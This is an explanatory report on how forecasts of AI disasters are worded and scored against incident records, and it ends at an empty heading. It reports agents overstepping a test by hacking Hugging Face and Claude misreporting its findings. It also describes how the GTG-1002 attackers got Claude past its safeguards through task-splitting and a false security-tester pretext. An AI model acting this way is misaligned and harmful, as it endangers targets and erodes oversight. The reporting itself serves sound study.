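# AI harms since 2022 compared with earlier forecasts of AI disasters

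## What counts as an AI disaster and how a forecast is scored

Since about 2021, forecasters, researchers and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have put dates and probabilities on serious harm from AI systems. The forecasts range from a first death tied to a chatbot to a single accident that kills 100 people or costs a billion dollars. Over roughly the same years, volunteers and news-scanning software have compiled a long record of AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system reportedly contributed to harm of any size.

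Most incidents in that record are small. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, whose numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The latest batch includes scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee, and a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), a running collection kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026. A forecast about 100 deaths concerns a far more serious event, and smaller incidents can't be added together to fulfil it unless the forecast covers cumulative harm.

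### The terms of a forecast

A forecast of an AI disaster must set a threshold for what counts, such as a number of deaths, a dollar amount or a kind of behaviour. It also needs a resolution, which is a ruling of Yes or No under criteria written in advance.

Some question writers convert deaths into dollars so they can combine them with financial damage. At $10 million per death, 100 deaths count the same as $1 billion of damage. Deaths are easier to count, because dollar losses are usually estimates and the writer has to decide whether to include indirect losses. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025, technology shares lost something like $1 trillion in value. A loosely worded question about economic damage from AI could have resolved Yes because of that drop, even though nothing had broken.

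The choice between one event and a yearly total can matter even more. The OECD monitor includes a Taiwanese crime syndicate that used AI voice-changing software in romance scams and took more than NT$900 million (roughly US$30 million) from over 20,000 people. It would take about thirty syndicates of that size to reach a billion dollars. That much is conceivable as a worldwide total for a year but very hard to imagine from a single event, so the same crimes could resolve a question about yearly losses as Yes and a question about a single event as No.

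AI harms also differ in whether someone intended them. A malfunction is an AI system behaving in a way its operators did not intend or expect, as when a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, where the water swept it away. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, as in the romance scams. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wanted a word that covered both. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), the slides for a talk, he recalls rejecting "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because they leave out intended harm, and settling on "incidents".

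The line between malfunction and misuse is not always clear. If a company's model carries out a request that the company meant it to refuse, McGregor counts that as both misuse and a security incident, and the failed safeguard could arguably be called a malfunction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. Under the definition used here, that was a malfunction, because the agents were supposed to hack but not to hack an outside company.

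Causation is even harder to judge. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. One entry in Atherton's batch concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, and sent no urgent warning to millions of people. The earthquake killed tens of thousands, some of whom might have got out with a few seconds' notice. If so, the missing warning was a but-for cause of their deaths, but nobody can identify them. This could be one of the largest AI disasters on record under a rule that counts any contribution to a disaster with 100 deaths (if the alert system counts as AI, which is also debatable), but it would be excluded under a rule that requires but-for cause for 100 identifiable deaths.

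The but-for test of causation also fits fraud badly. Swindlers impersonated relatives long before they could clone a voice, so any given theft might have happened without AI, even where AI makes many more thefts practical.

Organisations that record AI incidents deliberately use loose tests of causation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The AI Incident Database goes further and includes alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". These broad definitions suit a catalogue, but an incident recorded under either definition cannot by itself resolve a forecast that asks whether AI caused something.

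So a forecasting platform's staff, the question writer, a court or a regulator has to decide whether AI caused the harm. A court may never decide, because a settlement can end a case without any finding on cause. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled a suit over a teenager's suicide this way. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) places the case within a wider extension of product liability to software. Two forecasting questions about the same death can resolve in opposite ways if one accepts credible press reports and the other requires an official finding.

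### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has resolved, forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. A forecast of 0.4% scores 0.004², or 0.000016, if the event does not happen, and 0.996², or about 0.992, if it does.

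The near-perfect score is only weak evidence that the forecaster was right. A rival who said 5% would also have scored very well on the same No, at 0.0025, despite thinking a disaster was 12.5 times as likely. The No was 99.6% likely if the first forecaster was right and 95% likely if the rival was, so it barely favours the first forecaster. A Yes would have been much stronger evidence for the rival, but a single Yes would not prove the first forecaster wrong, because events with a 0.4% chance do sometimes happen.

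It would take many questions to tell the two apart. Suppose the true chance on each question is 5%. The rival then scores better by only about 0.002 a question on average, while luck moves the gap on each question by about ten times that much. It would take about 360 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Nobody has that many independent questions about AI disasters. Existing questions overlap, and a single bad year could resolve many of them together.

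Many of the forecasts also have deadlines that are still years away, so they have no Brier score yet. To ask what such a forecast implied for the years already past, one can convert it into a hazard rate, the chance per year of a first event. If the rate h stays constant, the probability of getting through T years without the event is e^(−hT). Setting that equal to 1 − p and solving gives

h = −ln(1 − p)/T

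Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within ten years. Assuming a constant rate, that is −ln(0.7)/10, or about 0.036 a year. The chance that the event happens within the first three years is then 1 − e^(−0.107), or about 10%. Because the forecast implies a 90% chance of three years without the event, such a period is hardly grounds for calling the forecast wrong.

The assumption of a constant rate is weak, because people who expect AI systems to become more capable and more widely used generally expect the danger to grow too. If the rate in the same example starts at zero and rises linearly, still giving a 30% chance over ten years, the chance of an event in the first three years is only about 3%. Early years without an event would then be even weaker evidence against the forecast, and an early event would be more surprising.

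### How the record is kept

McGregor started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. By the spring of 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

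The most quoted yearly totals appear in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Its 2026 edition gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to RockCyber. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025 in the same database. Both counts may be right, because editors keep adding old events, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing. The pace of new entries is a more current measure. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2025) starts at number 1153 in August 2025, so editors added 466 entries in the twelve months to the end of July 2026, though some of them describe events from years before.

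The OECD monitor works without contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues counted the collection, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards made up over a third. The bar for a hazard is low enough that recent examples include a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and a US Air Force plan to buy drones. Because the headline figure of 17,048 includes hazards, it is not a count of harms.

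Duplicates inflate the monitor's count further, because an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

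The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label each entry in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity, and adds no incidents of its own. It labels 51% of the incidents as intentionally caused. The MIT AI Risk Repository notes that this share has risen every year since 2021, while the share attributed to weak or unreliable systems has fallen. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all entries. Much of the growth in the record therefore comes from people using AI to deceive other people, which has little bearing on a forecast about AI systems that go wrong by themselves.

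### What moves the counts

A yearly count can rise because AI systems became more dangerous, because more people used them, or because journalists and editors paid more attention, and the count alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

Driverless cars offer a rare check on the AI Incident Database, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the database for the period from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded at most 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were almost uncorrelated (0.123), and allowing for late press coverage did not help much. Changes in the database's counts are therefore a poor guide to changes in the number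 of collisions, but this does not show that the press misses serious crashes, since part of the mismatch must come from minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover. When the database's incidents were divided by miles driven, the rate appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but chance could easily have produced that decline.

Wider use of chatbots can greatly increase the total number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of chatbot conversations on these subjects grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from around 60% to a third. The estimate rests heavily on figures that OpenAI published about its own product, extrapolated to its competitors, and the paper's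 model gives only a 59% probability that use is growing while harm per use falls. Still, the estimate is far higher than the three individual cases left in the OECD monitor, since almost none of these conversations become news.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton explains that his latest batch has a cluster of entries from Kosovo because reports of faked election videos led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The number of incidents can also rise while their share of all AI news falls, and the OECD observes that this share has fallen.

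Before an event enters a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise the part AI played, write it down and tell a person who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a funnel in which the losses multiply. An incident in which a chatbot shocks an English-speaking user is easily recorded. Harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never will be. Most failed attacks probably go unrecorded too, because attackers do not announce them. For forecasts of larger disasters, recognising AI's part is the most important step, because the press will report an accident that kills 100 people but may well miss the software that contributed to it.

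Companies that run AI systems know far more about what goes wrong with them than newspapers do, but legal risk discourages them from sharing it. As McGregor points out, an opposing lawyer would ask for any candid internal account of a failure, so firms tend to file complaints and bug reports and avoid calling anything an incident. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to report to the authorities, but only in the gravest cases, and neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in 2027, also without requiring public disclosure. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of reportable events and create a way to report them to the federal government, though McGregor expects a fight over its terms and thresholds.

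## The disaster forecasts and their thresholds

General forecasts of AI disasters come from websites where anyone can enter a probability or place a bet, and from surveys whose organisers choose the respondents.

The forecasting site Metaculus has an open question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, and publishes the median of all entries as its community prediction. The malfunction must cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars. Metaculus sets higher thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in another question that begins with the same words.

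Manifold is a betting site that runs mostly on play money, where the price of a bet on Yes serves as the probability. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, traders bet on whether AI will cause an incident that does $1 billion in damage or kills 100 people by the end of each year up to 2030. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a lower threshold, $100 million, and covers only 2026. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces a question that Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote in 2024 about the harm an AI system might do within three days.

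The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent survey results. It covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questioned AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. An earlier study for the same institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), turned interviews about AI risk into 75 forecasting questions, several with damage thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have catastrophic results by late 2030.

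| Forecast | When asked or read | Threshold | Deadline | Probability | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller question | October 2025, 141 forecasters | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 80% | Misuse; human negligence |
| Metaculus, larger question | October 2025, 41 forecasters | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% | Misuse; human negligence |
| Manifold, yearly question | 30 October 2025, 71 traders | $1 billion in one event, with each death counted as $10 million | End of each year | 2025: 8%; 2026: 25%; 2027: 45%; 2028: 54%; 2029: 62%; 2030: 71% | Share price falls; ordinary software bugs; simple narrow models; AI as a mere tool |
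| Manifold, Carlini's question | Written 2024, price undated, 3 traders | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion within three days | "By 2027" | 15% | Designs that a human reviewed and approved |
| Manifold, loss of control | 9 May 2026, 26 traders | Over $100 million | End of 2026 | 25% | Misuse; systems working as designed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% | Events not driven by AI; deliberate use as a weapon can count |
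| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | Experts: 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid | Catastrophes that AI does not directly cause |
| McCaslin and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 200 deaths or $2 billion; 100 deaths or $1 billion; 1,000 deaths or $10 billion | 2040; 2050; 2045 | Quick screening estimates only | Varies; each question has a further condition |
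| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% | Direct harm to animals and AI systems |

### Deaths against dollars

Most of these forecasts can come true through either deaths or financial losses, so the ratio between the two thresholds matters as much as their size. The ratio is $100,000 per death in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, $1 million in Carlini's question, $10 million in both the smaller Metaculus question and Oleg Eterevsky's yearly Manifold question, $200 million in the larger Metaculus question, and $2 billion in LEAP's question.

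The LEAP question is therefore mostly about deaths. If an AI system crashed an airliner and killed 60 people, the crash would meet LEAP's threshold but not Metaculus's threshold of 100 deaths. Manifold would count the deaths as $600 million, so damage to the aircraft and whatever it hit would have to add another $400 million to reach the $1 billion threshold.

If an AI agent wrecked a payment network, causing $5 billion in losses but no deaths, the smaller Metaculus question and the yearly Manifold question would both resolve Yes, provided their other criteria were met. The loss would have to reach $100 billion for LEAP and $200 billion for the larger Metaculus question. A forecaster could therefore give 80% to one of these forecasts and 10% to another without contradiction.

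The scale that Saeri and colleagues used sets a much lower threshold in dollars than in deaths. At $10 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million deaths on the same level. A disaster could easily reach that level with a small death toll. "Global democratic collapse" and similar intangible harms also count. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* summarised the top result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", but the experts gave no separate estimate for deaths.

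Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. In the paper's summary of the scale, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so losses between those amounts have no level.

### Who or what must be at fault

The two Metaculus questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude harm that a person ordered the system to cause and harm caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly. A strict reading of the negligence rule would exclude many accidents, since investigators can usually find someone who should have been monitoring the system. Forecasters who put the chance at 80% presumably expect the rule to be applied more leniently.

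Eterevsky takes the opposite view of negligence. When a trader asked about people who fail to check on an AI system even though their contract requires it, he called that a clear Yes. So the same accident could resolve Yes on Manifold and No on Metaculus, even if everyone agreed on what happened.

His examples of qualifying events, provided they do enough damage, are fairly concrete:

- an aircraft crashes while an AI system is piloting it;
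- a chatbot convinces 100 people to kill themselves;
- AI-led military hardware makes a strike that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened under manual direction;
- a building designed by an AI system collapses;
- an AI-led cyberattack, impossible without AI, causes a major outage or leak.

The chatbot example seems to conflict with his rule that cumulative damage from several incidents does not count, because a hundred suicides in different homes over several months look more like a hundred incidents than one.

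Misuse can qualify on Manifold if the AI system does the planning. A disaster would count if a person told an AI system to cause it and left the details to the system. An ordinary bomb that a terrorist built using ChatGPT would not count, because a manual would have served as well, but Eterevsky would count a new and much more powerful type of bomb that ChatGPT invented. Another trader wondered whether ChatGPT might have written the bug in the update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. Eterevsky was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted.

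He planned to resolve borderline years as N/A, which cancels the bets. Strictly speaking, the price then measures the chance of a Yes among years with a clear answer, so it could overstate the chance that he will ever rule Yes. He also said he might settle a borderline year at 50%, so traders couldn't be sure how their bets on such a year would be settled.

In Carlini's question, the AI system must be the "primary cause", which he explains as the party legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse would count if an AI system designed the bridge and nobody reviewed the design, but not if an engineer who knew that the system makes mistakes reviewed the design and signed it off, because the engineer would then be at fault. This condition could exclude a lot of professional work, because companies often keep a human reviewer so that somebody is accountable.

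Other market creators leave more to their own judgment. In a comment on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, its creator said that an event would count less as an AI disaster if workers or managers had made an obvious blunder, or if the laboratory had a poor safety record. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence kill a million people* excludes any incident whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. An incident might therefore not count toward a Yes if the developer had published a warning and released the system anyway.

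LEAP appears to be broader than the Metaculus questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected a major event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous and AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. Several of these causes involve people who intend harm, and the Metaculus questions would exclude much of that.

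### One event, repeated events or a running total

Eterevsky's question requires a single event, while Carlini's covers everything that happens within three days, including all deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault. If driverless fleets became common enough to kill about 330 people a day, they would reach Carlini's 1,000-death threshold without any unusual accident.

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* allows deaths from self-driving cars to accumulate over years. These deaths count if people blame the AI system, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The question could therefore resolve Yes because driverless cars had become widespread, even as total road deaths fell.

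Most of the damage questions from *Conditional Trees* require repeated harm or add a condition unrelated to damage. McCaslin and colleagues first interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The team turned these suggestions into questions with resolution criteria, though it left some unfinished.

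Three of them have thresholds close to those on the public sites:

- AI systems cause an event that kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion of damage by 2040, and another such event follows at least two years later, by 2050.
- An AI system causes at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage within a year, before 2050, and later analysis cannot attribute this entirely to human error or malice. In addition, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, or a successor, must believe that nobody will be able to fully interpret the largest AI models in the near future.
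- A company worth at least $1 billion causes 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage by 2045, which a panel of experts concludes would not have happened without AI. Harm of the same type and scale must then recur within five years.

A single disaster, however large, would not resolve any of these questions Yes. The extra conditions come from what the interviewees feared. A warning shot is a harmful event short of catastrophe that could change beliefs or policy. The person behind the 200-death question described warning shots from misaligned AI that meet with little political interest and no good ideas for a response. Political interest is hard to measure, so the question writers used a second disaster as evidence that the response to the first had failed. They also left out the condition that the AI be misaligned, so two terrorist attacks planned by AI might qualify.

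Another question counts cumulative damage. By 2040, AI systems must have accidentally caused at least 1,000 deaths or damage worth 0.001% of world GDP (a little over $1 billion today), and the harm in the last three years must remain close to its peak. McCaslin and colleagues set their highest threshold for AI-caused deaths short of extinction at more than a million within a year. Those deaths must also be against human intentions, and the global response must barely reduce the risk of a repeat.

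Eight superforecasters gave estimates for the full set of questions, spending about a minute on each. The team used these estimates to choose which questions deserved more attention. None of the three questions listed above was in the longer survey, so the study is more useful for its thresholds than for any probability of reaching them.

The million-death question was included. The eight superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 an average chance of 0.25%, and would multiply that figure by about 23 if the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues warn that one strong opinion can dominate the average in such a small group. Their expert sample was also unrepresentative, because they recruited it through recommendations from funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%. The policy half of the question also appears separately as Metaculus' *If,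 before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), where 23 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the response would be insufficient. That figure assumes the deaths have happened and doesn't measure how likely they are.

### When the panels expect a disaster

LEAP, a three-year project according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, repeatedly surveys the same panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. They are probably a broader group than the people interviewed for *Conditional Trees*, many of whom worked on AI risk.

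In Wave 9, participants estimated both the chance of a major event by 2050 and, assuming one happens, its date. On that assumption, experts and superforecasters alike gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. These are easy to mistake for unconditional forecasts. Multiplied by the experts' 62%, they become about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. For superforecasters the results are 35% and about 18%. (Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, since the middle respondent on one question may not be the middle respondent on the other.)

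The experts' figures correspond to a hazard rate of around 3% a year until 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% after that. These rates are surprisingly flat given how quickly the technology is improving. Perhaps the experts expect safeguards to improve too, or perhaps they were asked for round-number quartiles and didn't work out the yearly rates.

Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The corresponding chances by 2100 were 2% and 10%. Some participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill so many people, which is one possible reason the forecasts gave a fairly high chance of 50 deaths but a low chance of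 hundreds of millions.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided their probability for each risk among five levels of severity. The experts included corporate risk managers, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

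Assuming organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval reflects uncertainty about the panel's average opinion and may not indicate how wrong that opinion is. MIT Sloan reports that the figure fell to 12% with cost-effective safeguards, and five of the 24 risks remained above 10%.

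The 24 risks are not independent, and many are not separate events. A biological weapon designed with AI could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", while "competitive dynamics" describes a race that makes other disasters more likely. The percentages therefore cannot be combined with the formula for independent risks, under which eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues present their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and do not offer an overall probability of catastrophe. Most of the percentages also do not refer to a single event, so an annual list of accidents could not show whether the experts were right.

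### Disagreement that wording cannot explain

Different thresholds can explain the gap between LEAP and the smaller Metaculus question. LEAP's implied 16% by 2031 and Metaculus's 80% by the end of that year are compatible if most AI disasters cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill few people. Billion-dollar infrastructure failures and cyberattacks would fit that description, and LEAP participants mentioned those two sources most often.

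The larger Metaculus question is much harder to reconcile with LEAP. Any event that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion should also meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, unless LEAP has a much stricter test of causation. The chance on LEAP's question should therefore be at least as high, yet the 41 Metaculus forecasters gave 40% by the end of 2031, more than double the chance implied by the forecasts of LEAP's experts and superforecasters. The groups disagree about the danger. LEAP's estimates probably deserve more weight, because its organisers recruited the panel, while people who volunteer to forecast AI disasters may be unusually worried about them.

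The two Metaculus figures are also a little hard to reconcile. If disasters arrive independently at a constant rate, an 80% chance of at least one corresponds to about 1.6 expected events, and a 40% chance to about 0.5. Roughly one in three malfunctions that killed 100 people or cost $1 billion would then also kill 1,000 or cost $200 billion. Large disasters are usually much rarer relative to smaller ones. Different people answered the two questions, which may fully explain the mismatch.

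Even skilled forecasters can disagree widely on the same question. Samotsvety (2024), a group with a strong forecasting record, published six members' estimates for an AI precursor of existential risk, ranging from 1% to 40%. One forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%. The group's combined figure was 9.7%, but a simple average of the six estimates is about 17%. On the smaller Metaculus question, when it had 135 forecasters, the mean was 11 points below the median, so a minority must have given probabilities far below the published figure.

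### Thin trading and contradictory prices

Manifold's prices are least reliable where few people trade, and only three traders set the prices on Carlini's question. They put 64% on the lowest band (under 100 deaths or $100 million) and 5% on the highest (at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion). Manifold calculated an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion from these prices. Nearly all of that toll comes from the 5%, so one more trader could have changed it greatly.

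Some prediction market prices contradict each other. In early 2025, a series of markets on disasters before 2029 implied a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because 10,000 deaths would meet both thresholds. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, and none had corrected the discrepancy.

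The yearly question was more popular, but its prices were odd too. On 30 October 2025, traders on Manifold gave an 8% chance of a disaster by the end of that year. With two months left, this is equivalent to a chance of nearly 40% over a full year. The same prices implied about 18% for the whole of 2026 if 2025 passed safely, then 27% for 2027 and 16% for 2028. It's hard to see why 2028 should be so much safer than 2027. Some traders may have suspected that an earlier event would count, but the odd prices can be explained simply by the market being small and traders having little to gain from correcting them.

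Distant deadlines make this worse, because traders can earn more elsewhere than by waiting decades for a payout. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous market creator added that nobody can collect winnings on human extinction, so such markets behave more like opinion polls. He created markets on smaller death tolls because events could prove their forecasts wrong.

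## Cyber intrusions run with AI, and the 2025 espionage campaign

LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks among the likeliest causes of a major AI disaster, and hacking is one of the few fields where the dates given in forecasts of AI harm have already passed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned of AI-assisted hacking in 2018, before ChatGPT, and from 2023 onwards forecasters and the British government predicted when some of the dangers would arrive.

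### Forecasts about AI and hacking

Metaculus asked in *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) about attacks before 2025 that used large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) "in some important way". The final community prediction, from 132 forecasters, was 0.4%. Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final prediction, from 84 forecasters, was 0.5%. Both questions resolved No.

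The final Brier scores are 0.000016 for the LLM question and 0.000025 for the infrastructure question. Both are almost perfect, but they are weak evidence of foresight because forecasters could keep updating until 31 December 2024, when they knew nearly everything that had happened. The predictions from 2023 would be a much better test.

The No answer to the LLM question looks fair. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which hackers used or may have used AI, has 27 entries for 2024. In all of them, AI assisted a person, for example by faking an executive's voice, but did not carry out the attack itself.

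In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The NCSC uses terms such as "almost certainly" and "unlikely" to stand for ranges of probability. It expected most of the gain to come from improving familiar methods, especially researching targets and writing messages that trick people into giving up passwords. It judged that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would need expertise, money and good training data. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving through a network after a break-in, and novices none.

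In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the agency considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. It also expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers, which had already shrunk to days.

### What happened in GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in this attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology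 companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers had built software that divided an intrusion into small technical jobs and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, which for a while got past its training against harmful work. Most of the tools were ordinary, freely available programs for security testing, so the coordination was the new part.

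A human began each attack by choosing a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, often for several targets at once, and looked for weaknesses. When it found one, it prepared a way to exploit it and wrote up its findings for a human, who decided whether to go ahead. After the break-in, Claude gathered passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and moved further into the network. It searched the data it found and sorted it by intelligence value, and a human approved what to take. Claude kept detailed notes throughout, and Anthropic believes the attackers used the notes to hand over some of the compromised networks to other teams.

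Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company based this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it gives no formula. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest times are paired with the human's shortest, and longest with longest, the human accounted for about 3 to 5% of the working time, less than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic's estimate implies.

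Time spent is a poor measure of control, though. The attack needed people to choose the targets, approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide which data to take.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

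### How far to trust the account

Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The company's report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let outsiders search for the same attackers. It also gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to Chinese attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest as well, since it sells AI and the report closes by urging security teams to use AI for defence. The vendor AI CERTs mentions unnamed researchers who urged caution because independent validation was limited.

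There are also reasons to believe Anthropic. A company gains little from announcing that attackers used its product to break into government agencies. An advertisement would probably have left out the passages on Claude's mistakes. Only Anthropic had the records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, so nobody else could have written a comparable account. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaign happened roughly as described, and to treat "80 to 90%" as a rough estimate by an interested party.

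Later evidence makes the account more plausible but does not confirm it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. This claim also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, but parts of the report are easier to check. It lists indicators for a Russian operation, and Microsoft had already described one of that operation's methods in July 2026. Google's investigators have also found attackers who let AI agents do most of an intrusion. None of this identifies a victim of GTG-1002 or shows who was behind it.

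### Scoring the campaign against the forecasts

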